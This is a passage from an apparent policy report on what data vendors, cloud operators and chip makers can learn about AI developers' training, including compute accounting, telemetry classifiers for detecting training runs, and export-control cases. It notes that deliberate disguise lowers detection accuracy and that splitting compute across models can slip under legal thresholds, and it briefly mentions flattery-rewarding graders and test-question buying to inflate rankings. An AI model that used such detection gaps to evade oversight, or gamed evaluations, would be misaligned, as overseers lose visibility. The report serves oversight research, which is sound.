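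The people who check the contractors' work also aren't allowed to use AI or software that claims to detect it. They look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are also instructed not to explain their suspicions, because contractors who knew what gave them away could hide it better. These methods will miss careful cheats and may flag some honest contractors whose writing resembles AI's.

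A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose and sometimes chose at random. They doubted this made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too, and the arithmetic partly supports that view. Suppose honest raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one rating in ten is random, the better answer is chosen 77% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 1.21, but the better answer still scores higher.

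Ratings copied from an AI could do more damage than random errors, which partly cancel out, because many contractors using the same chatbot would copy the same preferences. If the chatbot rates flattering answers highly, so will the contractors, and hiring more raters who copy from it would not help. None of Cox's sources could say what share of ratings came from AI. A vendor's dismissal records would give only a minimum, because they leave out everyone the vendor failed to catch, but that would be more than an outsider has now.

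### The Mercor breach

Six months earlier, an attack on Mercor had given the public a rough idea of what a vendor keeps on its computers. On 27 March 2026 hackers released two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. The versions were online for only about 40 minutes, but they copied passwords and access keys from any machine that ran them. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected.

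Wired first reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which drew on that report, the hackers stole about four terabytes of data. Court filings and the hackers' claims described 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. The stolen data may have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. One affected person filed a class action on 1 April.

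Meta and other developers also worried that Mercor's files might reveal how each of them selected data, instructed annotators and planned its training, since Mercor worked for several of them at once. A competitor can copy a dataset fairly easily, but working out the method behind it is much harder, and developers had spent years and billions of dollars on their methods. The same information would be useful to an overseer, who could learn from the selection criteria what a developer wants more of and from the annotator instructions what earns credit.

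It is not clear that any such material leaked. The three categories of stolen files, which total slightly more than four terabytes, don't include training methods, but instructions and rubrics are mostly text and could fit into a tiny fraction of the source code or the database. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* says the attackers' identity was also uncertain. A group using the name Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and put the data up for auction, but the evidence pointed to another group, TeamPCP.

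Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely and said nothing in public. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. GRC Report found that Anthropic was also reviewing its exposure. Meta's decision suggests it took the risk to its training secrets seriously, although the loss of so much personal data might have been reason enough to pause. None of these accounts describes a safety problem in the stolen files. The breach is therefore decent evidence that a vendor holds information about training objectives, but it doesn't show whether those objectives were dangerous.

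### What a vendor can compare

Suppliers can see several leading developers at once, which few other observers can do. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Mercor bought Deeptune, which designs training environments, in July 2026. A vendor with all these clients can tell whether a new type of order is an industry trend or one developer's project. It may also notice that one developer pays for feedback on flattery or dangerous advice while another buys only tasks that make its model more capable. The second developer might be doing its safety work in-house, so the vendor should treat the difference as a reason to ask the developer about it.

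Some vendors also work for developers in rival countries. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms. In December 2026 the founders of two of Mercor's competitors, Scale AI and Micro1, criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, replied that Chinese clients bring in less than 1% of its revenue and denied helping them to copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* ("AI billionaires fall out over Mercor"). As competitors, the critics gain if customers lose trust in Mercor. However, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia,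 partly to win Chinese developers as clients.

Overseers wouldn't have to approach many vendors. Lawfare reports that, by one industry count, four US companies hold more than 75% of the market. The count doesn't show how much of that work is relevant to safety, and the smaller specialists may know more about training environments.

Exclusive contracts limit what a vendor can compare. A large vendor with several exclusive clients can still compare their orders, but a small firm that works for only one developer can't. Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs about four to five times as much as one the vendor can sell to anyone. But a faulty grader in a shared environment can train the same bad behavior into several developers' models, and the vendor may be the only company that knows who has a copy of the environment.

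Only a few people inside the vendor have this broad view. The contractors at Scale AI's platform Outlier mostly don't know who the client is. They work on projects with names such as "Cabbage Patch" and "Jellyfish Rubrics", and the company forbids them to discuss their guesses, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Managers who deal with clients are much better able to combine information from different projects. Because there are few of them, a developer could also guess more easily which of them had talked.

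### What happens after delivery

Even those managers don't know the final mix of training data. A developer can combine a vendor's tasks with its own, use some more often than others, or throw them away. An environment can also serve as a test, or produce examples of good work for the model to imitate. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for tests by 10 or 20 to one, so a vendor who assumes a task is for training will usually be right. One founder called it "pretty hard" to say how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning rather than to collect examples.

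The developer can measure a batch's effect by training with and without it. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅) reported in November 2026 that developers had begun to run such comparisons and had blacklisted vendors whose data was a mess. A blacklisted vendor may learn only that its orders have stopped. The same article relays reports that developers buy test questions to climb public rankings. Vendors would be among the first to notice this practice, which makes a model look more capable than it is and its published scores less useful to an overseer.

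A vendor's income depends on the companies it would be reporting. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic"), relays these figures from The Information and notes that Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor by July. Dataconomy reports that Scale AI lost important contracts with Google and OpenAI and turned to building environments. Specialist environment builders may depend on developers even more. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC describes a handful of developers as the main buyers and thinks Anthropic is the largest.

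A vendor has good commercial reasons to tell a client that a grader it bought is broken, because bad tasks waste expensive computing time and the vendor can lose its contract over them. But it has almost no commercial reason to tell a regulator that the client is rewarding the wrong thing. Mercor told investors that foundation-model companies would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. If that is right, losing one of them would hurt Mercor less. For now, a vendor that reported one developer would also have to worry about how the others would react.

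## What can cloud and data-centre operators see?

The operator of a data centre, which may be a cloud company or a developer that runs its own machines, knows when a large job starts, how many chips it uses and when it ends, but usually not what the model is learning. A data vendor, by contrast, may know exactly what a developer rewards, but cannot see what happens to its tasks once training begins.

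### What operators have on file

Operators collect a lot of information just to bill customers and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what operators hold, based on privacy policies, other public documents and conversations with large and small firms.

| Information | Examples | What an operator can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
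| Identity | Names, bank details, tax numbers, login locations | Who is renting the chips | Customers can give false details |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | It doesn't show what actually ran |
| Whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | How hard the chips worked, and which ones worked together | Different jobs can look alike |
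| Single machine | Chip utilisation, memory traffic | A finer version of the same picture | Only some operators collect it |
| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | What the model is learning | Operators normally can't keep or inspect it |

Operators also know how the chips are connected. Training one large model requires a fast network because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly. A customer who rents 20,000 closely connected chips is much more likely to be training a large model than one who rents the same number in small groups.

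Customers can reserve chips for days or months at a time, so a sales team may hear about a large run before it begins. The sales team sees the order, finance staff see the bill and engineers see the readings from the machines, so an employee who noticed something odd in one of these might need colleagues' help to make sense of it.

The contents of a customer's job are mostly off limits to the operator. Heim and colleagues note that operators open customers' data without permission only to keep the cluster healthy or when the law compels them, and that they typically audit their own staff's access. Communications-privacy law can also limit what operators disclose. Chip makers' engineers sometimes learn more than the operator because they help customers tune their software.

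### Securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer

Heim and colleagues proposed that governments regulate AI developers through operators, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. They described four roles that operators could play.

As a securer, the operator protects models and data from theft. Heim and colleagues thought existing security was good enough against most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

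Operators can keep records of who used which machines and when. If a model later caused an accident, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it. Operators already keep most of these records for their own purposes, so the main change would be how long they keep them and who may ask for them.

An operator acting as a verifier checks what its customers claim. If a developer declared that it had used its chips to train several small models, for example, the operator would check whether the pattern of use was consistent with that. It could refer discrepancies to a regulator.

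An operator acting as an enforcer restricts a customer's access to the machines. Operators can easily close an account, but they generally can't block a particular model because they don't know which model a customer is running.

Record keeping and verification matter most for warning signs. Both depend on the paper's central technical claim, that operators can identify a job's type (workload classification) and estimate its size (compute accounting) from data they mostly have already. Neither workload classification nor compute accounting requires the operator to read the customer's code or data.

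### How much computing did the job use?

Compute accounting is a multiplication:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time in seconds

An operation is a single calculation, usually an addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

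Suppose a customer rents 16,384 chips for 60 days. The manufacturer states a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly that of NVIDIA's H100, and the operator estimates utilisation at 40%. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is:

16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5,184,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. If the whole job trained one model, its training used more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one.

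The operator may have misjudged the utilisation, but that would hardly matter here, because the job passes the European threshold at any utilisation above about 12% and couldn't reach the Californian one even at 100%. The estimate would matter much more if the same job ran for 150 days.

| Utilisation | Total after 60 days | Total after 150 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
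| 50% | 4.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

The longer job crosses the Californian threshold at about 47%. An operator who assumed 40% when the true figure was 50% would wrongly conclude that the model fell outside the law. Instead of guessing, the operator can estimate the figure from the counters on the chips, the traffic to their memory or their power draw. Power draw is the roughest guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

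Peak speed can be misleading too, since manufacturers state different peaks for different number formats. Heim and colleagues calculated that about 60,000 H100s would need 90 days at 34% utilisation to perform 10²⁶ operations. That implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip. Using that figure would reduce the total in the 60-day example to 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

A harder problem is that the legal thresholds apply to individual models, while an operator measures a customer's total use. If the customer divided those 60 days equally among four models, each would have used about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. An operator's records can also understate a model's total. Anthropic has partnerships with both Amazon and Google, so neither company's records necessarily cover all the computing used for any one Anthropic model. An operator's figure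 is therefore an upper limit only on what one model used in that operator's data centres, and an overseer may need figures from several operators to learn the true total.

### What kind of job was it?

Operators can narrow down the type of job from the number of chips and the length of the rental alone. Very few customers need tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks unless they are training a large model. Heim and colleagues expected such training to have other recognisable features, including fairly constant utilisation, regular patterns of traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. By contrast, a model answering the public's questions constantly exchanges data with the outside world.

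Operators have commercial reasons to recognise these patterns. In interviews with Heim and colleagues, staff at six commercial providers indicated that firms often collect such data to understand what customers run and improve their service. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 18 kinds of computing job by power use and performance so that data centres could choose efficient settings for unfamiliar jobs. The same information may also help operators recognise training runs.

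Heim and colleagues reported that earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy at telling AI jobs apart, but mostly on jobs that researchers had run themselves under controlled conditions. Heim and colleagues also warned that even a 5% error rate could be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the idea on real hardware in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026). They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, which NVIDIA's chips supply without slowing the job down. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier of 400 voting decision trees to label each 30-second stretch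 as training or not.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on a chip model they had left out of its training data, and it still got more than 99% of undisguised cases right. An operator could therefore probably use such a classifier on new hardware without retraining it from scratch.

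When training is rare, even a 3% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training, and the same error rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would flag nearly all of the 20 training jobs along with 30 others, so three in five alarms would be false. The operator could ask the customer, or it could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, though it would then miss more training.

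The experiments were also much smaller than a frontier training run. They used at most eight chips at a time and about 117 chip-hours in total, whereas the 60-day example above would use nearly 24 million. Jobs spread over several chips were easier to identify than jobs on one, which is encouraging, but tests on eight chips can't show how well the method works on 16,000. The results also assume that the readings are genuine, which is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its own machines, but less so when a regulator has to rely on the company's figures.

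*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) proposes a method for a regulator in that position, based on measuring the electricity entering the building. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and they draw less power during the exchange. Each cycle takes about a second. The method searches the power readings for this rhythm and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, a technique also used in sonar and gravitational-wave research. Two readings a second are enough if the meter averages each over no more than half a second.

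All the detection results come from simulation. The simulated data centre ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs alongside one large job, either training or inference, that took about 90% of the peak power for AI computing. When nobody tried to hide a large training job, the method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings. It also raised false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training job. A day contains 288 recordings, so a data centre without one would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's recordings into a single test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

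Kimpson and colleagues based their simulation of training on published measurements, but they had to invent their model of inference and could not check it against a real data centre. Their method also detects a rhythm that other work can produce. Running a model over a huge batch of documents, for example, may repeat the same steps in a cycle like that of training. Rahman and Tajdari's result is therefore better evidence that operators can classify jobs today, while the power study is a good reason to meter a real facility. Deliberate disguise makes both methods less accurate. In the hardest cases Rahman and Tajdari tested, their method's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

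Both studies examine whether a model is training at all. An overseer would often want to know which stage of training it is in, because developers set most of the objectives described in the previous section during post-training. Heim and colleagues judged that operators could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and inference, but made no such claim for post-training. Much of reinforcement learning consists of producing answers, which is inference, so operators may have most difficulty identifying the stage at which rubrics and training environments shape the model.

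### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

An operator can use its records to confirm a suspicion that came from elsewhere, as a case from 2025 shows. On 6 August *The Guardian* reported claims that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms of service forbid such use, and on 15 August the company announced a review.

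In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* what the review had found so far. He said that reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without ever opening the ministry's content. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

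Microsoft bills customers for storage, so it presumably had much of this information before the article appeared. But a defence ministry could have many reasons to buy a large amount of storage, so the figures became significant only after other people had described what the files contained. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian*'s sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

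The case is a useful precedent for overseers, although it concerns a customer's use of cloud services rather than the training of a model, and the account of the review comes from the company under scrutiny. For example, a contractor might report that a developer is secretly training a model on dangerous material, but be unable to prove that any large training run took place. The operator's records could show whether one did, without anyone opening the developer's files. If they showed no such run, the overseer would have good reason to doubt at least part of the report.

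### Encryption while the chips are working

Cloud companies have long encrypted data in storage and as it moves between machines. A chip normally has to work on decrypted data, so someone with enough control over the machine could in principle read it. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that hides the customer's code and data from the operator even during the calculation. NVIDIA's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

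This matters when an emergency, a serious fault or a court order would otherwise give an operator a reason to look at customers' content, because the operator may then have nothing readable to hand over. It makes little difference to an operator that never looks. The operator still knows who the customer is and how many chips they rented and for how long, and it can still measure the machines' power use. The protected mode may block some readings from inside the chip, in which case classification would have to rely more on the remaining information.

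The same technology could let customers prove things that operators can't currently check. The protected hardware can issue a signed statement about the code it ran, and an outsider can verify the signature without seeing the code. A developer might use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test or had not trained on a particular dataset. Heim and colleagues considered this promising but noted that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. It would also provide few warnings at first, because the customer chooses what to prove and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer.

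### When the operator is an investor or a rival

Microsoft partners with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while developing their own models. Heim and colleagues note that competition authorities in the United States and Britain have scrutinised such ties.

A cloud operator that also invests in a developer may learn about the developer's plans, finances and future need for chips through negotiations separate from its cloud operations. This could help it interpret a sudden rise in the developer's computing. But if its report leads a regulator to delay the model, it stands to lose money on its investment as well as rent.

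An operator that competes with the developer has the opposite incentive, because it might gain if the developer were delayed. A regulator would therefore have to ask whether its warning was sincere. Developers know this and have good reason to keep competing operators from learning when they train and on what scale, even if they have nothing dangerous to hide. A regulator can reduce the problem by asking every operator for the same records at fixed times, so that no company has to decide whether to accuse a partner or competitor.

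When a developer runs its own data centres, as Google and Meta do, no independent company keeps the records. The engineers who see the power draw work for the same firm as the researchers who design the model. Heim and colleagues argue that reporting rules should cover these companies too, so that none can avoid them by classifying its computing as internal. But a report from the developer's own operations department is a much weaker check than one from an independent operator.

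### Know-your-customer rules since 2023

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to check a customer's identity before giving them access to advanced chips. Under the proposal, they would verify the identity of customers who used more than a certain amount of computing, keep records, and report those who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Microsoft had already called for similar rules.

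The Biden administration took up part of the idea the same month. Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and US developers to report their own large training runs. On 29 January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a detailed rule that would have made US cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify their foreign customers and report to the government. The law firm Akin Gump summarised the proposal in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

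The proposal covered much more than frontier AI. It also implemented an older order against cyberattacks, so companies would have had to verify every foreign customer, including those renting a single ordinary server. Many kinds of business therefore had an interest in the rule. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group whose members, most of them small or medium-sized, include web hosts and domain registries. According to Heim and colleagues, critics of the broad requirement argued that it would invade privacy, do little to stop cyberattacks and make US cloud companies less competitive.

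Egan and Heim had already replied to the privacy objection by pointing out that operators know how much computing each customer uses, so a scheme based on that information would not require them to pry any further. Heim and colleagues added that a scheme limited to frontier AI would affect only a few firms. These are good arguments for a narrow scheme, but they don't justify a rule that covers every foreign customer. They also leave out the difference between a company holding information for billing and a government receiving it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that analysing some technical readings could expose details of a customer's data.

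The broad rule seems to have stalled. President Trump's administration rescinded Executive Order 14110, one of the rule's two legal bases, in January 2025. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI policy, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

US policy then concentrated on keeping computing power away from China. This meant revising a 2009 decision by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Bureau had decided renting out computing capacity was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that cloud services for training Chinese companies' models might need a licence if the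 provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to the research firm Kharon.

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Bureau regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as their export. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

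In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that controls where chips go instead of regulating cloud services directly. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres and chip exporters have to investigate who their customers are and who owns or controls them.

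The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so about 750 such chips reach the threshold. The cluster in the earlier example is more than 20 times that size. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

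This is a know-your-customer duty, but it does much less for safety than what Egan and Heim proposed. It covers Chinese companies' use of the chips even when that use is harmless, but not a US developer training a dangerous model in Virginia. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know the purpose of its customer's computing job, which is the kind of information its own records are worst at revealing.

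### The same bill for a different model

Training with either set of weights in the previous section's café rubric would use the same chips and about the same power. Similarly, xAI's decision to start labelling sexual content need not have changed its electricity use. An operator sees the scale and timing of training well, but it would have seen nothing unusual in either case.

Operators know little about how a finished model behaves. They can estimate how heavily people use it from the number of chips and the amount of network traffic, but they can't read its answers. The main exception is behaviour that affects the network. Operators already look for fraud and security threats, so if a model began attacking other companies' computers, the operator's security staff might trace the attack to a customer's account. They might not be able to tell whether a person or the model had directed it.

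## What can chip makers see?

Chip makers sell to many cloud companies, so they can see beyond the data centres of any one company. From its orders, NVIDIA can learn who is acquiring computing power across much of the industry. It also learns about customers from engineers who help them tune their software, and from data that installed chips send back. TSMC, which manufactures chips, learns about its customers from their orders and holds their chip designs.

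### Sales and shipping records

An order shows who is buying, how many chips of which type they want, and where and when to deliver them. Large orders come well before training starts, so they are among the earliest signs of what a developer is planning. The number and type of chips also limit how much computing the buyer can do with them. But NVIDIA sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors, and the company that ends up with them may rent them to somebody else. NVIDIA's sales records therefore may not show which developer is using the chips.

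NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, show how little a seller may be able to explain about a large customer. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. NVIDIA says the decision was voluntary, since the government had not blacklisted Megaspeed or sent an "is informed" letter, which formally tells a supplier that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer.

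On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told two House committees in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. After 11 hours of questions he accepted that some NVIDIA chips had ended up in China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees. The Republican majority said that Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Megaspeed had bought, what checks NVIDIA had made or why it had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Two days later Huang told a Senate hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

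A chief executive may not know the details of one account, and NVIDIA presumably has the number of chips on file. But its top lawyer, Tim Teter, gave no better answer the day after Huang's interview, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the House Select Committee on China. In it, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called NVIDIA "unable - or unwilling" to uncover basic facts about its customers and pointed out that news organisations had found out more with fewer resources. He is campaigning for stricter export controls, so he has a reason to put this harshly.

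Reuters examined internal documents in which Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer, recorded $13.3 billion of contracts involving NVIDIA equipment in 2024 and 2025, some of them with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) points out that even these records neither prove that the equipment reached China nor identify everyone who used it. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US government put it on a trade restrictions list on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after NVIDIA stopped supplying it.

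### Red flags

Under US export guidance, suppliers should look for "red flags", which are signs that a buyer may be hiding the real user, purpose or destination of a product. For example, a customer may refuse to say what the product is for, offer to pay cash for a very expensive item, turn down routine installation and training, or name a freight company as the final destination.

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added red flags for AI chips. One is a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the US controls of October 2022. Another is a data centre that can't show it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips it has ordered. The second is easy to check. An H100 can draw about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. A buyer whose building has a 2-megawatt supply can't be planning to run them all there.

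A supplier that notices a red flag has to ask questions. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it must drop the sale or put the facts to the Bureau in a licence application. The rules treat a supplier that deliberately avoids the facts as if it knew them. However, a supplier can usually comply by declining the sale without reporting it. The government may then never hear about the customer, who is free to try another distributor.

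The red flags are also designed to catch smuggling and forbidden users. A well-known US developer with a large, properly equipped data centre would raise none of them, whatever model it was training.

### NVIDIA's engineers and DeepSeek

Engineers who help a customer tune its software can learn things that invoices don't show. On 28 January 2026, Moolenaar wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about documents on the Chinese developer DeepSeek that NVIDIA had produced for the House Select Committee on China (2026). He wrote that NVIDIA's staff had helped DeepSeek train much more efficiently through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware".

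Co-design means fitting the training method and the chips to each other. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which NVIDIA had made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips than the H100 has. DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while they exchanged results, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are quicker to process and use less memory. An engineer helping with this needs to know roughly how large the model is, how the developer divides it among the chips and how long the chips sit idle, but not which answers earn reward.

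Moolenaar also quoted an internal NVIDIA report: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek had published the same sentence in December 2024, in the abstract of its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The technical report also uses the phrase about co-design to describe DeepSeek's own work.

The figure is therefore poor evidence that NVIDIA had inside knowledge. The documents cover NVIDIA's activities in 2024, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. If an employee wrote the passage before DeepSeek's report appeared, the figure was not yet public. But Moolenaar gave no date for the passage, and the identical wording makes it more likely that someone at NVIDIA copied it from the published report. For the same reason, the phrase about co-design doesn't show how much NVIDIA contributed.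 Other documents may show that, and NVIDIA didn't deny helping in the reply that Reuters printed. DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (May 2025) gives more detail about the co-design and recommends changes to future hardware.

Knowing earlier how efficiently DeepSeek was training would have been valuable. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as V3, and used a better chip, the H100. Anyone who judged DeepSeek's prospects by counting its chips would have badly underestimated it. Even after DeepSeek published its figure, some people doubted it, and an engineer who had worked on the training might have had the inside knowledge to confirm or refute it.

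DeepSeek's breakdown of the total also shows why GPU-hours reveal so little about a model's objectives. The last column assumes that each stage used all 2,048 chips in the company's cluster.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of total | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% | 54 days |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | 4.3% | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | 2.4 hours |
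| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **100%** | **57 days** |

Post-training, the stage that sets most of a model's objectives, used too little computing to noticeably change DeepSeek's total. It takes a larger share of computing today, so a chip maker might notice this stage, but would still not see what the model was learning. The total also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so it understates the computing needed to develop the model.

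Moolenaar's main concern was that the Chinese military later used DeepSeek's models. He conceded that NVIDIA could not have learned this from public sources at the time. DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, he wrote, and "Nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor." His evidence of military use includes an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, which drew on Chinese military procurement records. NVIDIA's engineers could have learned how capable DeepSeek was becoming, and the procurement records showed who was adopting its models, but neither was enough to reveal the whole problem. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, so a military hospital can run one without telling DeepSeek or NVIDIA.

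NVIDIA replied that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the country's military to depend on American technology. This doesn't address Moolenaar's point that NVIDIA couldn't tell who would end up benefiting from its help. He used that point to call for strict enforcement of a new rule requiring exporters of the H200, a more powerful chip, to certify that their chips won't serve military users in China. He supported the rule but wanted clearer guidance on applying it. If NVIDIA couldn't foresee the military's use of DeepSeek, an exporter's certificate may offer little assurance on its own.

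### TSMC and the chip in Huawei's processor

In October 2024 the chip manufacturer TSMC reported a problem to the US government, but an outside firm had found it first. US rules had stopped TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made. Reuters reported that TechInsights told TSMC before publishing the finding, and that TSMC then notified the Commerce Department.

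TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI, and in January 2025 it blacklisted Sophgo.

TechInsights could show that TSMC had made the chip, but only TSMC could look up which customer had ordered it. The report gave direct, detailed evidence that anyone with the right equipment could check by opening another processor, but it came late. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told him TSMC made more than two million of these chips and that Huawei had all of them. TSMC had the design and the orders throughout, and might have caught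 the problem much sooner by comparing them with Huawei's known products.

### Data from installed chips

NVIDIA is now trying to keep track of some chips after it sells them. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, checks the identity and location of chips so that export officials can audit them. According to the headline of an early November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud companies in the region reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced a wider expansion of its export compliance. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), it will require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

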